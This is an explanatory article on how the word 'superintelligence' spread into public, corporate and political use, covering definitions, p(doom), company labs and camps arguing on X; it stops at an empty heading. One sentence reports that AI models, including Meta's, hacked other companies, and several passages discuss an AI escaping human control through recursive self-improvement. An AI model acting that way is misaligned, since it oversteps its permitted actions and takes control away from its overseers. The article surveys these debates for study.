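# Superintelligence on social media: how the public uses, frames and disputes the word

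## What does "superintelligence" mean, and how did the word leave expert circles?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains. People who write about it today nearly always mean a computer system, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, but the older literature also covers enhanced human brains and networks of people and machines. For decades, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. It is now a subject of bestselling books and petitions, and companies put the word in their names. Some people who argue about the subject no longer consider it remote; the forecasting group Sentinel, for example, expects superhuman AI around 2028.

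### What the word covers

The usual definition comes from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. He defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...".

The definition requires an intellect, which excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom (1998) had already explained in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that such bodies can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition also requires superiority across many domains, which excludes machines such as pocket calculators. Computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks from arithmetic to chess, as the computer scientist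 Wilks (2019) pointed out.

In a hospital, a program that reads chest X-rays more accurately than any radiologist is superhuman at that one task, but it cannot draw up the staff rota. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An AGI could read the X-rays, draw up the rota, argue with insurers and write grant applications, each about as well as a competent employee. A superintelligence would do each of these jobs far better than the best specialist, and would be far better than medical researchers at devising new treatments.

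Bostrom's 2014 wording compares the machine with "humans", while the 1998 wording sets a higher bar, "the best human brains". Neither specifies how much better the machine must be. Yudkowsky (2016) tried to be more exact in the wiki entry *Superintelligent*, which uses a five-step scale for performance within one domain: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" covers games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw and no intellect can do better. AGI has no agreed definition either, and people online often use the two terms interchangeably.

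### From a technical serial to the bestseller list

The idea is older than Bostrom's definition. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

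That paper came out in *Advances in Computers*, a technical serial, so its first readers were specialists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, says it appeared in the popular magazine *New Scientist*, but Virginia Tech's library record contradicts this. The centre also notes that Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The film showed cinema audiences a dangerous machine intelligence decades before most of them could have come across the word "superintelligence".

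The idea next reached aerospace engineers and technically curious lay people. Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, and *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine, printed a slightly changed version. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, quoted Good at length and was already using the word "superintelligence". Vinge thought most speculation about it pictured only a human-like mind running very fast, and that a mind different in kind would be a much bigger change. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years, for example, might never arrive at a human insight. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The paper also predicted that the notion would become "a commonplace" as the event drew closer, a forecast that has held up rather well.

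For the rest of the 1990s, discussion of superintelligence was mostly small and online. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes a discussion group of "Extropians", libertarians who wanted to remake the human species through technology. In that group, artificial superintelligence was at least as much a hope as a threat, because members wanted to use it to end disease and even death. Bostrom found the group in 1996. Two years later, in *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), he gave the Extropians' mailing list nearly the same definition of superintelligence that appeared in a futures-studies journal that year.

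Until 2014, the long-term risks of AI were discussed mainly in conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books, as Brundage wrote in a review of Bostrom's book. The book gave the subject a respectable academic publisher. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then publicised it on Twitter. Pasick (2014), *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces two of his posts from 3 August 2014. In one, he recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he hoped that humans are not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported days later that users had retweeted and favourited the recommendation thousands of times. The book ranked seventeenth on the *New York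 Times* list of science bestsellers for that month, and Bill Gates also recommended it.

The word was now reaching technology executives, their followers and readers of general news. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Khatchadourian quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian observed that both sides appeared in caricature because the dispute took place mostly on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals. Wilks later complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without analysing its methods in any detail.

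The open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), reached those researchers. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. Etzioni signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind, alongside Bostrom, Musk and Stephen Hawking. Such a mixed group could sign because the letter was mild. The signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and they asked for research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the letter. The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), covers near-term matters such as wages, self-driving cars and software security before it turns to systems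 that might "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks", a phrase that falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by the BBC, CNBC, *The Telegraph* and others. The letter therefore also brought the subject to news readers, though often as a warning. The BBC's headline, for example, was that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research.

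Eight years later, the Center for AI Safety expressed the same concern much more bluntly. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a research and advocacy non-profit, explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a single sentence might open up discussion. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including top executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

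This time the warning also reached heads of government. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, retweeted the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it very carefully. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the warning in her annual State of the Union speech and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). But the statement does not contain the word "superintelligence" either. These two documents did the most to make the concern respectable, first among researchers and then among politicians, so anyone who searches old posts for the word will miss much of the discussion of the idea.

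*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared on 16 September 2025. Bostrom's book had come from a university press, but this one came from Little, Brown, a large trade publisher, and was written for readers with no background in the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers train modern AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, they cannot specify what a system will end up pursuing. A superintelligence, they say, would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare, compete with people for the resources they need, and win. They therefore want a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI development.

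The book made the *New York Times* bestseller lists, but reviewers were sharply split. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow", while Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. Even the book's subtitle varied, with "Superintelligent AI" in the British edition and "Superhuman AI" in the American one.

Some people close to the subject still doubted that it would ever catch on. In a 2025 forum exchange, one participant asked when people "en masse" would grasp the possible consequences of superintelligence. Another replied that the answer might be never, and cited cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, as a precedent. That idea has been around for some sixty years, and only a few thousand people take it seriously. The second participant suggested that superintelligence might be similarly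 ignored, with wars and celebrity deaths filling the headlines until the day it exists. The first objected that people can ignore cryonics, whereas AI will change their lives whether they seek it out or not.

"Never" was only one of several possibilities in that reply, and it was wrong as a forecast of whether the public would discuss superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and in September 2026 a researcher's resignation post from Anthropic set off a surge of attention to AI risk. The writer also warned that mass opinions about superintelligence might not fit the templates familiar to people who had discussed it for years, and that warning has held up better. Bestseller ranks and retweets can suggest that many people have heard the word, but they don't measure whether those people share a definition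 of it.

### Existential risk, p(doom) and framing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might qualify even if humanity survived. The 2023 statement covers only extinction.

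People online summarize their view of the danger as p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation looks more exact than it is. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside catastrophes from lesser systems, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. That person could honestly post either "20%" or "40%", depending on whether the figure assumes that superintelligence arrives. People also use different time limits and definitions of "doom". The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim that puts the chance of catastrophe near 100% if superintelligence is built, but leaves open how likely it is to be built.

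A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how someone presents a subject. One source is the emphasis frame, a message that stresses one side of the subject. The 2015 letter mentions both the end of disease and the need to avoid pitfalls, and a journalist could fairly build a story on either. The comparison with nuclear weapons, which Musk made in 2014 and the Center for AI Safety made in 2023, is also an emphasis frame. It directs attention to destruction and state control, and away from topics such as medicine or wages.

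A pollster can also change only the wording of a question about a policy, for instance by asking whether a government should "forbid" a technology or "not allow" it, or by adding a "not sure" option. Respondents learn nothing new about AI from such a change, so a large gap between the two versions suggests that their opinions are loosely held or that the wording is influencing their answers. A shift after an emphasis frame is harder to interpret, because people may have reasonably changed their minds after the message raised something they hadn't considered. Some changes that seem to affect only the wording also change the subject of the question, as when a pollster replaces "superintelligence" with "advanced AI".

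### Limits of the evidence

Platforms restrict the data that outside researchers can collect and mostly display counts, so records of this discussion are partial. Views measure how often a platform displayed or played a post, not how many people saw it, and each platform defines them differently. The thousands of retweets and favourites on Musk's 2014 post likewise do not show how many people read it or agreed with it.

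Most of the available sources are in English, and most concern the United States. The Future of Life Institute also offered its 2015 letter in Chinese, German, Japanese and Russian, but we can learn almost nothing from English-language accounts about how readers in those languages received it. The people who post about superintelligence are also a self-selected group, in which AI researchers, company staff, investors and campaigners are easy to find. Their posts are good evidence of which arguments are circulating, but finding out what the public thinks requires surveys that also reach people who never post.

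## How do companies and politicians use the word, and is it more than marketing?

Technology companies now put "superintelligence" in the names of their laboratories and use it to describe their laboratories' purpose. Some companies define the word, and their definitions tend to suit what they sell. Much of this is marketing, but some of the people who use the word seem to mean it literally, and marketing doesn't easily explain several things they have said and done since 2025. Politicians use the word even more loosely. Donald Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" three weeks after calling the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

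### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

Until about 2024 the industry's usual word for its goal was AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mattered legally, because OpenAI could withhold new technology from Microsoft, its main backer, once it reached AGI. According to Siegler's July 2025 essay *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, OpenAI's board had to determine that a model was AGI, and OpenAI had to provide evidence that the model could earn investors more than $100 billion. Microsoft could reasonably dispute the earnings evidence, but could challenge the board's decision only by suing. Siegler adds that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own work on AGI.

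Siegler thinks this quarrel helped push the industry towards the newer word. *Narrative power in the AI era*, an essay by the investor Foundation Capital, makes the same argument more bluntly, saying that calling its goal superintelligence let OpenAI talk about the future without touching the "AGI tripwires" in its contract.

The way Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses these words only partly fits this theory. In June 2025 he blogged that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By July, Siegler noticed, he was often saying "AGI" again. That summer he also told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported in an article about the industry's retreat from the word. Then, on a podcast that Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* transcribes, he proposed that everyone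 agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". That would be an odd remark from someone trying to avoid triggering a contract clause about AGI, although it may have carried less risk because the two companies had renegotiated their deal by then.

The switch from "AGI" to "superintelligence" also has a more innocent explanation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022. ChatGPT was general in some sense but not at human level in most ways, so two people using the term could mean completely different machines. If some listeners think AGI has already arrived, a speaker who wants to discuss something more powerful needs another word. The contract also can't explain every early adopter, since one of the first companies to put "superintelligence" in its name was new and had no such agreement to escape.

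Many readers may not have noticed the switch. Siegler quotes a July 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that refers to "AI superintelligence, or AGI", as if the two were the same thing.

### What each company promises

Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Fortune (2024) noted that they chose the name to reflect the company's purpose. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure. It doesn't say what a superintelligence is, or how anyone would know that safety was ahead. The statement ends by inviting engineers to join, so the name also helps the company recruit.

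Meta adopted the word a year later. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling firm Scale AI, as chief AI officer. He wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". The next month, in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an assistant that would help them achieve their goals and even "be a better friend". He claimed that other companies wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He expected people to use this assistant mainly through devices such as smart glasses, which Meta makes.

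Zuckerberg's second and much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared in August 2026. Its closest thing to a definition is "superintelligence beyond human capacity". Most of its examples are domestic, such as Zuckerberg's own AI agent monitoring his sleep and planning recipes for baking with a daughter. Near the end, he discusses a system that improves itself until it commands more intelligence than everyone else combined, which he calls "the singular superintelligence we fear". The same word therefore covers both a kitchen helper and something close to Bostrom's superhuman intellect, and readers have to work out which one Meta is offering.

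Microsoft uses the phrase "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, was using it by July 2025, when, according to Siegler, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still kept it from pursuing AGI. In November, after the companies had renegotiated the contract, Suleyman launched a team to build humanist superintelligence. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes the earlier deal as a clear limit on what Suleyman could do.

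Of the company texts, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) distinguishes AGI from superintelligence most clearly: AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond it. But for humanist superintelligence, Suleyman wants systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. The main example is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hard cases, against about 20% for the best human doctors. Because it only does diagnosis, it falls short of the usual definition of superintelligence. In a related announcement by Suleyman, Microsoft's one-sentence definition of the humanist kind is "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", which doesn't require the AI to be better than humans at anything.

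Altman gave OpenAI's version on the podcast. His "candidate definition" is a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person can, even one with AI assistance. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition because the human competitor can also use AI, but narrower because it lists three leadership jobs rather than virtually all domains.

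Altman defines superintelligence by performance, whereas Meta's and Microsoft's adjectives for it are mostly about control. Meta's "personal" means that each user directs the system, and Microsoft's "humanist" means that people keep it within limits. Neither company can demonstrate that a superintelligence would behave this way before it has built one. Suleyman more or less admits this, writing that nobody in the field has "a reassuring answer" to the question of how to guarantee safety.

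### The case that the word is a tool of power

Siegler concluded that without concrete definitions "it's all just marketing". In December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, went further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that talk of superintelligence is "a sophisticated apparatus of power". He says executives warn of a catastrophe and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, a role that requires enormous investment, light regulation and a small circle of decision-makers.

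In O'Sullivan's account, forecasts of human-level AI persuade people largely through repetition. Forecasters have promised it "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. The date is always near enough to justify investment now and distant enough to delay accountability. When executives add that nobody can stop progress, they present a business decision as something outside anyone's control. Regulators hold back, money and researchers flow to the companies, and the forecast looks more plausible because people have acted on it. O'Sullivan argues that the public also pays less attention to harms that AI already causes, such as the algorithmic management of warehouse workers.

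O'Sullivan's best evidence is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire them all, and the board agreed to his return. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set the rhetoric aside when it conflicts with capital. That is a plausible account of Microsoft's behavior but a less convincing one of the employees', since they may have believed in the mission and thought Altman the best person to lead it.

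The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, made a similar case earlier in 2025 about the word AGI. Its researchers call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve anything would justify any sacrifice made to build it. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' emissions by arguing that humans won't coordinate to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. People proposing older technological fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work. The researchers also think AGI talk sidelines people with first-hand knowledge of a field, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

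AI Now extends this complaint to critics who warn of existential risk, arguing that they advertise the products they want to restrain when they describe AI systems as all-powerful. O'Sullivan is a little kinder to them, and concedes that Bostrom and others clarified questions of control, which later helped more practical work on safety.

### Do the companies behave as if they meant it?

Both critiques show that companies benefit from the word. This doesn't settle whether the speakers are right, or whether they believe what they say, since people often profit from sincere beliefs. The marketing theory also risks fitting any evidence, because it can explain an executive's warning as a way to look indispensable and a reassurance as a way to sell the product. Companies' actions are more informative when the sales pitch and the word's literal meaning would lead them to act differently.

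In January 2025, after rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI went viral on X, Sam Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). A company interested only in hype could have stayed silent, so this counts slightly against the crudest version of the marketing theory. But two weeks earlier Altman had been telling the public that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so he was partly calming excitement he had helped to create.

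Money is harder to interpret. According to Altman, Meta offered researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that Zuckerberg expects a great deal from AI. But a company might pay that much to build a very good assistant, without believing that AI will surpass human intelligence. By March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting a $30 billion valuation for Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product did not exist. The word clearly helps to sell shares, but a company with nothing else to sell has little reason to choose this goal unless its founders think they can reach it.

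O'Sullivan's claim about regulation has held up less well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for responsible development in the autumn of 2026, and Altman publicly agreed to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but these are still commitments to let outsiders look inside. O'Sullivan's theory predicts that executives would use their special role to keep outsiders away.

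Some people have also made sacrifices for their beliefs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. One person's account of what colleagues believe is limited evidence, but Coxon gave up a job to offer it. The idea is also much older than the industry's marketing. Good wrote about it in 1965 and Bostrom in 1998, when neither had an AI product to promote.

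The critics' technical claims have held up worst. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", and cited scholars who thought large models could only reflect and remix what humans had already made. It also cited a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers were unimpressed by tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because the questions were closed-ended and had known answers. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that AI helped to prove in November 2026, because there was no known proof to copy.

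O'Sullivan's description of superintelligence as a receding horizon, always a couple of decades away, also seems less apt now. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Altman's rivals expected this even sooner. These forecasts still come from interested parties, but the predicted wait is getting shorter.

Readers can no longer dismiss the word on the ground that the underlying technology is shallow. But success in mathematics doesn't make today's models superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, or show that a company can keep its promises about medicine or the climate. AI Now's 2025 demand that companies explain how AGI would solve such problems is still reasonable.

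### Alexandr Wang's warning

A warning from Wang, Meta's AI chief, is the hardest case to explain as marketing. On 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence would arrive soon and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes the post. Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

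Wang was using "superintelligence" literally, to refer to the declared goal of the laboratory he runs, not to a baking assistant or a diagnostic tool.

The marketing theory can explain some of this. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta "has struggled to keep up with rivals", and a company that is behind may benefit if everyone agrees to slow down. The news that prompted the post was also about a rival's success. When the podcaster Jon Favreau called on officials to stop the laboratories from handing over control, Wang replied that he was proud of Meta's safety work and pointed to Zuckerberg's proposal that every laboratory spend the vast majority of its computing power on serving people rather than on self-improving AI.

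That proposal suits Meta well, because serving billions of people is already its business. PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising" in Zuckerberg's August essay, although Meta had earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta must do enough self-improvement research "to remain competitive", so the plan would limit that work without ending it. Wang objected only to the "fully unconstrained" kind.

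The alarm is harder to explain as advertising. In August Zuckerberg had called it surprising that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom", and Wang, his chief AI officer, was now adding to that talk. Zuckerberg had written in a newspaper article that July, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it. Wang's complaint about inevitability applies to that sentence as much as to anything a rival has said. The complaint also contradicts the rhetoric that O'Sullivan considers essential to the industry's power.

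The post also gave Meta's opponents an argument. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which would presumably close Wang's laboratory. Wang may have misjudged the reaction, so the unwelcome result doesn't prove that he was sincere.

On balance, commercial interest explains the remedy Wang endorsed better than it explains the warning. It seems likely that he meant the warning and chose the solution his employer already favoured. But he gave up little by posting, and Meta could provide much stronger evidence of sincerity by cutting its own research on self-improving systems while its rivals continued theirs.

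When Zuckerberg's essay came out, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought that it, or anyone, could control something far more capable than existing AI models. Chan and Ortutay report that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions.

### Trump's "hoax" and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 14 September 2026 Trump published a burst of posts on Truth Social, his own platform. In one, he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" (reproduced in an Associated Press report in The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). In another, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea of robots marching into cities. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he compared these fears with warnings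 about climate change, which he also rejects. He described efforts to limit AI as a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail.

These widely quoted lines are about "AI" and don't contain the word "superintelligence". They use the word "hoax", which accuses somebody of deception rather than of making a mistaken forecast, so the argument shifts from machines to people's motives. Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. O'Sullivan is suspicious of the same executives, but he thinks their warnings help the industry, while Trump treats such warnings as part of an attack on it.

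Three weeks later, shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, would lead it (*Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

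Nothing in that remit requires greater-than-human intelligence. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) calls the body "a new federal AI task force" in its headline, which is probably the better description. Written as two words, "super intelligence" sounds like praise for American technology, and adding "Force" recalls the Space Force, the military branch Trump created in his first term. The name lets him celebrate AI's power without accepting the danger Bostrom attached to it. Elon Musk used the abbreviation "SI" in a similar way on the day of Wang's post, when he wrote that SpaceX had landed a craft without AI but would use "a lot of SI" in future.

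Ansari supports a bill in Congress called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A ban needs a definition that a court could apply, and the companies' definitions would be of little help. A ban on systems "beyond human capacity" might outlaw a chess program, and applying Altman's test would require letting a machine try to do the president's job.

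## Who argues about superintelligence online, and how do the platforms differ?

In the most sustained argument about superintelligence that researchers have mapped, several hundred specialists and commentators on X disagree mainly about how soon it could arrive and whether anyone could control it. People who discuss AI on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube talk much more about jobs, art, fake videos and the AI tools they already use. Bluesky users mostly mock the idea of superintelligence, while some people on Truth Social take it seriously. Much of this evidence comes from AI models that labelled posts in bulk, so the broad contrasts are more reliable than the exact percentages.

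### Four kinds of post

*VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts public talk about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad the writer thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable the writer thinks it is. Trajectory is how fast the writer expects technical progress, adoption and effects on society to happen, which can move at different speeds. For example, an AI system might find a promising drug in days, while patient trials and official approval still take years.

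Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, uses the three dimensions to distinguish four narratives common in the United States: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The table gives one invented reaction of each kind to a laboratory's hypothetical announcement that its new model has designed an antibiotic.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Invented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
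| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast | "A new antibiotic in one weekend! Superintelligence will cure everything by 2030." |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast | "Today it designs a cure. In two years something smarter designs a plague, and nobody can switch it off." |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow | "It's autocomplete. It remixed some old papers, wasted a town's electricity and will never understand biology." |
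| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | "Nice result. See you in ten years, after the trials." |

Hype and doom posts make the same claims about how powerful AI is and how fast it is moving, and differ only in whether they present this as good or bad. A post that said only "Superintelligence by 2028, nothing will be the same" could belong to either group. Doom and denial posts are both hostile to AI, but their writers would disagree about whether it works. Morris sees a tension within denial, because many of its proponents call AI ineffective while warning that its rapid adoption will do harm. But both claims can be true, as when a company replaces its staff with a chatbot that does the job badly.

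The labels "hype" and "doom" fit posts better than people, because the same person can appear under both. Morris lists essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as examples of hype, but both men also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which she discusses under doom. Geoffrey Hinton also appears under both. He thinks AI consciousness is possible or even likely, a view Morris treats as a variant of hype, and in various interviews he has put his p(doom) at 10%, 20% or even 50%.

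Morris argues that all four narratives exaggerate something. People who believe the hype expect others to adopt AI almost at once, but self-driving taxis have spread slowly even though, she says, they are safer than human drivers. The doom narrative may put people off useful medical tools, or make AI sound so effective that they trust it too much. Morris counters the denial narrative by citing AI's usefulness in programming, medicine and mathematics. The normalcy narrative may leave the public unprepared, because laboratories are already using AI to speed up their own research.

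The criticisms of denial and normalcy have held up well, at least on technical progress, given what AI has since done in mathematics. The criticism of doom is weaker. Morris worries that doom leads people to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but Hinton and others dispute that the probability is so low, and a post with the valence, effectiveness and trajectory of doom can still be right.

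### Five camps on X

Brooks and Dupuis (2025) tried to map the people who argue about AI most seriously on X. They published their results as *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Brooks started with about 50 hand-picked accounts and used data on who follows whom to find and rank others. An AI model scored how relevant each account's posts were to AI. Brooks left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each of the top 740 or so accounts, for a total of about 400,000. The accounts were then sorted into five groups based on AI summaries of their views.

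Brooks calls the first group the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment". Its members expect AGI or superintelligence within five to ten years and think it could be catastrophic, but they regard the danger as an engineering and governance problem that people can solve. They want government safety institutes, outside auditors, and tests of whether a model could copy itself without permission or help someone make a biological weapon. They also want company policies that tie the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. They think development should continue while these measures are put in place.

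The "High P(doom)ers" believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone by default. They think today's methods for making AI behave are superficial patches that will fail once a system is smarter than its makers, and that competition between laboratories makes catastrophe almost inevitable. They want an international moratorium, enforced by tracking computer chips and monitoring large computing projects. Some accuse mainstream researchers of "safetywashing", or making dangerous work look responsible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that people in this group don't claim to know what a superintelligence would do after escaping human control, only that human life would be unlikely to survive it. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

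The "Frontier Capability Maximizers" think the most direct route to AGI is more computing power, more data and better algorithms. They treat safety as a parallel engineering task, in which developers release a product, find out how it fails and fix it. They also think it is crucial that responsible developers reach AGI first, so speed is part of their safety argument.

The "Open Source Democratizers" worry most about a few companies controlling AI. They want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can run, inspect and modify it. They argue that more people would then find flaws, and no company could gain a monopoly. They would regulate what people do with AI rather than license the technology.

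Finally, the "Paradigm Skeptics" think large language models are powerful pattern matchers that lack basic parts of intelligence, such as a reliable grasp of cause and effect. They don't think AGI is imminent, and they believe bias, exploited workers and environmental damage deserve more attention than speculation about extinction. Their technical claim is harder to defend now that AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but their complaint about present harms doesn't depend on that claim.

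Morris's scheme fits some of these groups better than others. The maximizers are close to hype, the high p(doom) group to doom, and the skeptics fall somewhere between denial and normalcy. The pragmatic group holds the doom view of AI's power and speed but thinks people can manage the danger. The democratizers mostly argue about who should control AI, and none of Morris's three dimensions covers that.

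An account was more likely to appear on the map if the first 50 people, or others they followed, paid attention to it. The cap on followers excludes Elon Musk, who has done more than almost anyone to publicise the word. The five groups therefore describe an expert network and its regular commentators, and their relative sizes would be a poor guide to opinion among ordinary X users. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have no group of their own, though many would presumably fit among the maximizers or the democratizers.

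### What the experts disagree about

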